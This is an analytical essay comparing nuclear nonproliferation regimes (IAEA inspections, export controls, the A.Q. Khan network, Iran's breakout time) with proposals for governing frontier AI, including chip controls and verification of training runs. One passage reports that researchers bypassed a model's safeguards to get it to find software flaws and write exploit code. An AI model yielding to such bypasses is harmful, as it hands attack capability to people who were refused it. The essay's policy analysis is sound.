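Ansari recommends that the chips, like IAEA seals, be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. A determined person can break a seal, but inspectors will usually see that it is broken. A government with a good laboratory might alter a few chips without leaving obvious signs, but altering thousands would be impractical. A secret flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip.

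### Objections to the model

The most serious technical objection is that a developer can copy a finished AI model, delete the records and use the chips for something else. By contrast, the uranium hidden in Syria was still there when inspectors arrived, and dust can reveal a nuclear plant years later. Daley's answer is to monitor training runs while they happen, which works for the largest runs if they still need large data centres. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though these models are far smaller than frontier models.

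AI also moves much faster than nuclear diplomacy. The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant 12 years after the agency opened, and got the Additional Protocol after 40 years. An AI agency could begin with visits and a chip register while engineers worked on better tools. But monthly visits would not be enough, because a developer with a million chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's between visits.

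The reprocessing plant that the IAEA inspected in 1969 was a commercial one in New York State, which weakens the objection that AI companies are privately owned. Ehinger and Johnson explain that many of the inspectors' methods came from the plant's customers, who already sent people to watch the measurements because they were paying for the results. IAEA inspectors check an existing national system, so governments would need to pass laws making AI companies keep accounts. Inspections would be riskier for AI companies, though, because a rival could learn a lot from the details of a training run but gains little from knowing how many fuel rods a power company has.

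Others object that countries have not agreed on what makes AI dangerous. There is no AI equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium, and Ansari cites research showing that models well below proposed computing limits can still be risky. Lowering the limits enough to cover those models would disrupt much ordinary research and business. Governments could still agree on a limit for the largest training runs without claiming that everything below it was safe. The IAEA's quantities are also practical conventions, and it keeps using them even where its material accounting cannot meet its detection goals.

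The hardest problem would be getting the leading AI countries to accept inspections. In the five recognised nuclear powers, the IAEA inspects only selected facilities that the governments have volunteered, and those governments can withdraw material from safeguards. Two of these powers, the United States and China, have most of the leading AI developers, and an AI agency would need more access in both countries than the IAEA has ever had. The two might accept inspections if each could inspect the other, as Washington and Moscow did under the INF Treaty. An international agency could then concentrate on large data centres in other countries, where its work would be much closer to what the IAEA does now.

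## Export controls and the A.Q. Khan network

IAEA inspectors check how a country uses its nuclear equipment. Export controls work earlier, by keeping the equipment from buyers who refuse inspection. The countries that make the equipment have to agree on the terms of these controls, because a buyer turned away by one seller can try another.

### Trigger lists and conditions of sale

The NPT obliges exporters to require safeguards on nuclear material and on equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, but does not list that equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, 15 supplier countries met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle the question. According to the Zangger Committee's own history, the suppliers also wanted fair commercial competition. A company that insisted on inspections could otherwise lose orders to one that did not.

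They wrote a trigger list, so called because the sale of anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. The seller must get a buyer without nuclear weapons to promise that it will not use the goods for nuclear explosives, will accept safeguards, and will resell only to countries that accept them too. Members decide by consensus. Their decisions are not legally binding, so each government has to put them into its own export law.

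India's 1974 test persuaded the main suppliers that they needed stricter rules, and that France, which had not joined the NPT, had to take part. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in London in November 1975. In 1977 its members agreed on guidelines calling for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they could not agree to demand safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country. A government could therefore accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of a plant it had built itself.

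The group closed this gap in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, much of Iraq's effort had gone into buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover, so members agreed on a second list, with 67 categories of such goods. The group now has 48 members, but it is not based on a treaty and cannot punish members that break its rules.

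### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule barred members from selling reactors or fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons and kept some plants closed to inspectors. In September 2008, at the United States' request, the group agreed by consensus to let members supply India's inspected civilian plants. The group's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008) lists India's commitments, including following the group's export guidelines and continuing its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

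The pacifist organisation WILPF complained that Washington had put "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that opposed the waiver. The waiver did not specifically ban sales of enrichment technology to India. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States persuaded other members not to insist on a ban, partly because those members expected the group to adopt a general rule against such sales to countries outside the NPT. The group adopted that rule in 2011.

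Every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has a veto, but small countries found it hard to use theirs against the United States. China has had less difficulty, and has blocked India from joining since 2016. Supporters of India's exemption could argue that India, unlike Pakistan, had not sold its nuclear technology to others. But the exemption still showed other governments that a country could build the bomb and regain its foreign suppliers 34 years later.

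### Stolen designs and European parts

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, enriched uranium with centrifuges, which spin it very fast to separate its isotopes. Khan saw secret designs, partly because his employer needed someone to translate them from German. Dutch officials became suspicious in 1975 and had him moved to less sensitive work, but did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, a minister at the time, later said that the CIA had asked them to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. In December 1975, Khan returned to Pakistan with the designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers.

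Pakistan's buyers then ordered parts from European companies, because a request for whole centrifuges would have attracted attention. A Dutch company sold them about 6,500 steel tubes over its government's objections, arguing that the tubes needed no export licence. Britain put one type of electrical equipment on its control list only after Pakistan had received a first batch. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of seeking secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because nobody had served the summons properly. Pakistan could probably make weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan returned.

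### Khan's customers

The middlemen who had bought for Pakistan could also buy for others.

| Customer | What the network supplied | What the customer did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 1987 | Drawings and sample centrifuges, then parts for about 500 more | Copied them, and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade |
| Libya, from 1997 | About 20 centrifuges, many parts, uranium gas and a bomb design | Never ran an enrichment plant |
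| North Korea, 1990s | About two dozen centrifuges, by the account of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf | Showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 |

For the Libyan order, the network no longer needed European factories for everything. A Malaysian company made many of the parts and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Middlemen shipped them through Dubai, a busy port with weak export controls. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members had assumed that only they could make such parts. Pakistan's government says that Khan acted alone, but the dealings with North Korea in particular are hard to explain without help from the armed forces.

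American and British intelligence agencies watched the network for several years and recruited people inside it. In October 2003 they had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy, where officials unloaded centrifuge parts. Libya was already holding secret talks with London and Washington, and in December it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. Its centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge, as a photograph published with the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* shows. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

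The long surveillance helped expose the whole network, but by the time the agencies acted, Iran already had the designs and was making its own parts.

### Resolution 1540 and interdiction

In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to outlaw proliferation by private individuals and companies and to control its exports. It covered countries like Malaysia that the suppliers' groups had left out. But governments report on their own progress, many have few trained customs officers, and the resolution sets no penalty for doing nothing.

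The United States had also started the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, and more than 100 countries now support it. They share intelligence and rehearse stopping suspicious cargo. The initiative created no new right to board ships on the high seas, so a navy normally needs permission from the country where the ship is registered. The United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large ship registries to get that permission quickly.

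### Whether the controls bought time

These reforms assume that a country without an advanced nuclear industry must import what it needs. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects this in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that nearly any country could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he examined 21 centrifuge programmes. According to MIT News, he found that today's policies would not have stopped past programmes. Since secret centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, Kemp wants institutions to concentrate on why countries seek the bomb.

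The programs Khan supplied progressed slowly, which suggests that export controls held them back. Pakistan needed about ten years even with stolen designs, Iran took 19 years from its first purchase to its announcement, and Libya got nowhere. But export controls explain only part of this. Iran was at war until 1988 and short of money afterwards. Libya received thousands of parts despite the controls and still failed because it had too few engineers who could use them.

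The fact that these governments went to smugglers at all is better evidence that the controls worked. If they could have built centrifuges quickly at home, they would have had little reason to pay Khan's prices and risk discovery. Controls left them to choose between a slow programme of their own and a faster one that intelligence agencies could infiltrate. This probably delayed countries with weak industry by several years, and Libya lost its programme as a result. Controls would do much less to stop a country with good engineers, and Kemp's argument gets stronger as machine tools improve and spread.

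### Chips compared with fissile material

Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear supplier control as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that buyers can't get elsewhere. Advanced AI chips currently meet this condition fairly well. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The comparison is more mixed in other respects.

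| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is made | Enrichment and reprocessing plants in more than a dozen countries | Very few factories, which rely on one company's machines |
| Sites that use it | Reactors and fuel plants, though a secret centrifuge plant can be small | For frontier training, data centres that use as much power as a city |
| Detection in transit | Gives off radiation, though shielding can hide uranium | Gives off nothing distinctive |
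| Civilian demand | Very little for weapon-grade material | Millions of chips a year |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Tens of thousands for frontier training, a few servers to run a stolen model |
| Weaker substitutes | Reactor-grade uranium will not make a bomb in any quantity | More of a slower chip will do much of the same work |
| Effect of better methods | Small | Cuts the computing needed by about two-thirds a year |

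Civilian demand is the biggest obstacle to controlling chip sales. A request for weapon-grade uranium is suspicious in itself, whereas an order for 10,000 chips could come from a bank, a university or a film studio. Customs officers have to find out who the real customer is, as they had to with Khan's steel tubes.

Suppose chip controls limit a country to a tenth of the leader's computing power, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. That country could match today's best model in about two years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). But the leader can use the better algorithms too, and would still have ten times as much computing power. Chip controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to permanently denying a country a dangerous capability, the aim of nuclear controls.

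Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to develop substitutes. They think the useful question is how to use the delay the controls create.

### American chip controls

The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, without waiting for other countries to agree. The main international group for dual-use exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its lists. The United States claimed authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their chipmaking machines. This was faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's method, but it left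 the rules vulnerable to changes in American politics.

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips had all been H100s in one cluster, they could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had put a made-up company's labels on Nvidia chips and exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth.

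Some chips reached China through ordinary orders. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for the company appeared to match one in a Huawei AI processor.

The Trump administration has also traded controls away, suspending for one year, in November 2025, a rule that covered subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China in return suspended new controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. Rare earths give China a chokepoint of its own, which no country that was denied nuclear equipment ever had.

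In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences by default for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says that the department now considers applications case by case, if American buyers have enough supply and an American laboratory has tested the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control agency, said that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

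Other changes tightened the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance of 31 May confirming that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence even if its data centre is in another country. But Chinese companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned, for example in Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also now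 need licences for the chips themselves, unless they are American-owned.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 manages 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units. The limit therefore equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

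At 40% of peak speed, 758 chips would need about 53 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule therefore allows ordinary business use and some research but rules out frontier training at any one site. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together. The rule's weak point is probably the word "knows", since a Chinese company could rent through a front company, much as Khan's middlemen used front companies to buy.

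China's own chips are improving but remain scarce. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The same year, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell, which gave domestic makers more customers. The restrictions on chipmaking machines may last longer than those on chips, because room-sized machines are harder to smuggle and maintain.

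### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export control from hardware to AI models. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a few organisations that defend software got Mythos 5, which had fewer. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States, from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

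*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two legal tools that the department probably used. The "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block chip sales to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to a model.

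Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to grant the power that the letter relied on. The November rule mostly avoids this problem by licensing the movement and use of the chips. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order.

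The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company, which is what suppliers' groups exist to prevent. The case for controlling Mythos 5 was stronger, since Anthropic itself calls it better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

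On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that a model offered online has no inventory, storage facility or site to visit, and that an American could pass its answers to a foreigner. But such a model is easier to control than a centrifuge in one respect, because its developer can withdraw access. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, whereas nobody could recall Khan's drawings from Iran. A developer can do this only while it keeps the weights to itself.

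Companies could read the Zangger Committee's list before they signed a contract, but AI developers have no such list. The November rule deleted the entry for model weights, which the Biden administration had added to the American control list in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that officials reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them as a formal control. Developers would then know the rules in advance, but for the rules to work, suppliers in other countries would have to adopt them too, and Chinese companies that give their weights away have little reason to do so.

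## Breakout time and the Iran nuclear deal

Iran began buying from Khan's network in 1987. Export controls slowed it, but by 2013 it was running more than 10,000 centrifuges. Other governments could no longer keep the technology from Iran, so they tried to lengthen its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make the material for a bomb. That would give them time to respond if Iran started making it.

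### Calculating breakout time

The basic formula is

breakout time = material needed for one bomb ÷ rate of production

The material needed is usually the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In an example from the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, a programme that can make 12 such quantities a year has a breakout time of one month.

How fast a country can produce weapon-grade uranium depends on how many centrifuges it has, how well they work and how enriched the starting material is. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says that reaching 20% enrichment takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A plant that needs ten months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium would need only about one month if it started with enough 20% material, so a stockpile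 of enriched uranium can matter more than the number of centrifuges.

Analysts have to guess some of the other inputs, such as how many centrifuges would break and how quickly engineers could rearrange the machines for higher enrichment. They often assume the worst case, so published estimates can differ a good deal.

Breakout time also excludes the work of turning the material into a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that Iran would need a year for this work but could do it while enriching uranium. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build a bomb. Iran would probably also want more than one untested weapon before it faced the consequences, and building several would take longer.

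The official estimates also did not cover secret plants. American officials long thought that Iran was more likely to make bomb material at an undeclared site than at a declared one, an approach sometimes called "sneak-out". Corey Hinderstein, a former official who helped carry out the 2015 deal, wrote that sneak-out would take longer. But a slow secret programme could still give other governments less warning than a fast one at inspected plants. Neither the IAEA nor the US government has published evidence that Iran is making bomb material secretly.

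### Latency and Japan

The Arms Control Association points out that every country has a breakout time, though for most it would be many years. Specialists say a country has latency if it has the technology to build a bomb but has not built one. Japan, the standard example, has enriched uranium and reprocessed fuel for decades. It keeps almost nine tonnes of separated plutonium at home and about four times as much in Britain and France. The plutonium in Japan amounts to more than a thousand significant quantities of 8 kg each.

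By the usual definition, then, Japan's breakout time is zero. Japan would still have to design and build the weapons, and plutonium from power reactors is less suitable for them. It accepts the IAEA's strongest inspections, and few governments treat its stockpile as an emergency. Breakout time measures only what a country could do. Governments worried far more about Iran, even when it had no separated plutonium or weapon-grade uranium, because they distrusted its intentions.

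### Turning a year into limits

During the negotiations, Secretary of State John Kerry promised to extend Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Jon Wolfsthal, an Obama administration official, later explained that a year was meant to be long enough to organise an international response. An official also told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had helped in "selling it politically", according to its report *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024).

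The negotiators turned the one-year target into limits that inspectors could measure. The target does not appear in the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

| | Iran in 2013 | Limit under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile | About 200 kg of uranium gas at 20%, and enough at 3.67% for half a dozen bombs after further enrichment | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 15 years |
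| Centrifuges enriching uranium | More than 10,000 | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Plutonium | An unfinished reactor at Arak | A redesigned reactor and no reprocessing | 15 years |

By the simple formula, halving the number of centrifuges would only have doubled the breakout time, to four to six months. Much of the remaining increase had to come from the smaller stockpile. The permitted 300 kg was far too little for a bomb, so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of natural uranium first.

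A one-year breakout time would have been of little use without a way to detect the attempt. If inspectors had taken two months to detect a breakout, governments would have had ten months left to stop it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the deal added reporting requirements and gave the IAEA a right to timely inspections at undeclared sites. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, argued in 2021 that Iran was unlikely to attempt a breakout even if it would take less than a year, because the deal's monitoring would almost certainly expose the attempt.

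### After the American withdrawal

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in steps it announced to inspectors in advance. In February 2021 it ended the deal's extra monitoring, and that April it began enriching to 60%, which no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has done.

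| Date | Published estimate of breakout time | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of November 2013 | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| January 2016 to early 2019 | About 12 months | Obama administration, and a similar estimate from Trump's intelligence director in 2019 |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
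| March 2023 | 10–15 days | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

The slightly longer estimate in 2023 probably reflects different assumptions, since Iran was still adding to its stockpile. By then a return to the old limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iranian engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges and could have used them in a breakout.

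Iran did not build a bomb even with a breakout time of about a week. American intelligence agencies said publicly in 2025 that Iran was not building one and that its leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States hit three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

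The agency estimates in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The number of significant quantities in it is

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

This fits the IAEA's judgement that the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. In September 2025 Iran agreed on procedures for inspectors to return, but cancelled the agreement in November. Early in 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, and the agency asked to inspect. Iran and the United States were holding indirect talks that February, with the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked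 again.

This second war seems to have done little to the nuclear programme. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May that, before June 2025, American intelligence estimated Iran would need three to six months to make the material and build a bomb. The estimate afterwards was nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 had not changed it. Most American strikes were on conventional forces, and Brewer told Reuters that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may have delayed Iran by more than these estimates suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that US government strategy documents differ on whether the 2025 strikes "significantly degraded" the programme or "obliterated" it.

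A truce in April stopped most of the fighting. In June American officials read out a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). But the United States and Iran have not settled what will happen to the uranium. In November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that not "a single atom" of it would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That does not rule out diluting it inside Iran, though inspectors would have to be there to confirm it.

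IAEA inspectors still have no access to Iran's enrichment sites. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but China and Russia can veto any sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The agency reported on 13 November that it does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

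Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time confidently. The agency does not know how much of the enriched uranium survived, and it has not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. American and Iranian officials say that Iran is not enriching uranium, but inspectors cannot verify this. A small hidden plant might be enough to produce weapons-grade uranium, because uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment.

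### Whether the deal worked

The deal's supporters can say that the limits worked until governments abandoned them. Breakout time stayed at about a year while Iran complied, and it fell to days only after the United States left the deal.

Critics say that the limits merely postponed the problem. The cap on centrifuges was due to begin lapsing in January 2026. The Arms Control Association expected other restrictions to hold Iran's enrichment capacity steady until year 13 of the deal. But President Obama himself said that by years 13 to 15 breakout time would have shrunk "almost down to zero", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* Iran would then have had a large enrichment industry, permitted by the deal.

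The critics are right about the deal's design, but the crisis came years before the late stage they feared. If everyone had kept to the deal, Iran would still have almost no enriched uranium in December 2026, and inspectors would be in its plants. Its stockpile would stay under the 300 kg limit until about 2031. Governments might or might not have used those years to negotiate an extension.

Bombing also only postponed the problem. By American estimates, the 2025 strikes added between three and nine months to the time Iran needed to build a complete bomb. The deal had added nine or ten months to breakout time, which is only part of the time needed to build a bomb, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The deal also gave inspectors more access, while after the strikes they lost nearly all of their access.

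### Breakout time for AI

The same formula works for a country or company that secretly starts a training run forbidden by an agreement. Suppose the forbidden run takes 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed. The time in seconds is

10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 4×10^14)

With 10,000 chips the run takes about 290 days, and with 100,000 it takes about 29. Negotiators could also start from a target breakout time and work backwards, as they did with Iran. To keep it to at least a year, they would have to make sure nobody had more than about 7,900 unmonitored chips.

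That limit would not last long. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds a year, then a year later the same 7,900 chips could produce an equally capable model in about four months instead of twelve. Better algorithms would shorten breakout time, as advanced centrifuges did for Iran. A partly trained model would also shorten it, as a stockpile of 20% enriched uranium does. A developer who had legally completed nine-tenths of the run and saved the result could finish on 10,000 chips in 29 days, instead of the 290 needed for the full run.

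The warning has to come before the run ends, because a developer can copy the finished weights. If monitors needed two weeks to notice and confirm a 29-day run, governments would have about two weeks to agree on a response and carry it out. Daley recommends penalties that rise in steps, beginning with measures such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. If governments agreed on these in advance, they would not have to negotiate them during those two weeks.

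Iran would have needed months to turn weapon-grade uranium into a bomb, which gave other countries a second chance to stop it. Governments would have much less chance to stop the use of a finished AI model. The sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would not destroy weights already copied to a hard drive elsewhere. The IAEA still cannot account for 440 kg of uranium after 18 months, and a hard drive is far easier to hide. Governments could limit the owner's access to chips for running the hidden model, but only if they knew it existed.

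## Why states seek or give up the bomb, and how well this was forecast

Iran got within about two weeks of having enough material for a bomb without building one, and many other countries have stopped much earlier. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cites an estimate that about thirty countries could have built nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Only ten have done so. Researchers have therefore asked what makes a country's leaders want a bomb.

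### Security, domestic politics and prestige

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compares three explanations for why states build the bomb. The usual explanation is security, meaning that a country builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat and cannot rely on an ally to deter it. On this view, the bomb spread in a chain, as the Soviet Union responded to the United States, China to both, India to China, and Pakistan to India.

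The second explanation is domestic politics. Nuclear scientists want funds, officers want new weapons and politicians want votes, and they may push a programme through whether or not the country needs it. Sagan thinks this fits India best. After China's test in 1964, India neither rushed to build a bomb nor consistently sought a nuclear ally. The head of its atomic energy commission, Homi Bhabha, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. When India tested in 1974, Indira Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular. Her defence minister heard about the decision ten days before the test, and her public support rose by a third in the month after it.

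The third explanation is that leaders see having the bomb, or not having it, as a mark of the kind of country they run. France made its first decisions about the bomb in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis that supposedly convinced it not to rely on Washington. West Germany, Italy and others faced the same Soviet threat but did not build bombs. De Gaulle valued the weapon largely because it showed that France was still a great power.

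Sagan criticizes scholars for starting from a decision to build a bomb and working backwards until they find a threat that must have caused it. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own explanations, since almost every leader has domestic troubles and some interest in prestige. He acknowledges that his evidence on India is not proof.

### Five countries that stopped

| Country | What it gave up | What it got |
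|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six bombs | No payment, but a way out of diplomatic isolation |
| Ukraine, 1994–96 | More than 4,000 Soviet weapons on its territory | American money, reactor fuel and security assurances |
| Sweden, 1960s | Weapons research and plans to make plutonium | No formal deal, but access to American reactor technology and fuel |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Centrifuges, uranium and a bomb design | An end to American sanctions, and restored relations |
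| South Korea, 1970s | A weapons programme and a French reprocessing plant | Continued American protection and help with power reactors |

South Korea fits the security explanation best. President Park Chung-hee started the programme after Washington announced in 1970 that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops. He cancelled the French plant in 1976, after American officials threatened to withhold reactor loans and reconsider the alliance.

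South Africa is harder to classify. President de Klerk said the bombs were meant to deter a Soviet-backed attack, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. But Sagan points out that research began in 1971 and that the prime minister approved building explosive devices in 1974. The first device was too big for an aircraft to drop. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, and officials burned the programme's records. Both actions suggest that they did not want a future black government to inherit the bombs. But the timing is weaker evidence than Sagan implies, because an agreement on Namibia's independence had already reduced the military threat in 1988.

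Ukraine's parliament renounced nuclear weapons in 1990 to support its claim to independence from Moscow. Support for keeping them then grew from 18% of Ukrainians in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993. Sagan argues that the NPT helped persuade Ukraine to give them up, because the treaty meant that keeping them would put Ukraine in the company of Iraq and North Korea rather than France. The treaty also made it easier for Western governments to threaten sanctions together. Practical difficulties mattered too, since Moscow still controlled the launch codes.

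Sweden's military commander asked for nuclear weapons in 1954, but the governing Social Democrats were split, and the prime minister put off the decision while research continued. By the mid-1960s many officers feared that a bomb would use up the money for aircraft. Swedish leaders also expected some American help in a war, so Sweden had both domestic and security reasons to give up the bomb.

Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme because he wanted to end sanctions and protect his rule, and because the programme was producing nothing. Rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew him in 2011. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, but seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nobody can show that nuclear weapons would have kept Gaddafi or Ukraine safe, but both cases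 make it harder to persuade other governments to disarm in return for promises.

Farago (2025) compares several cases in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* and concludes that security considerations also shape domestic politics and norms. This seems right for South Korea and Sweden. It is less convincing for France, unless one can explain why its neighbours drew a different conclusion from the same threat.

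### Allies, sanctions and leaders

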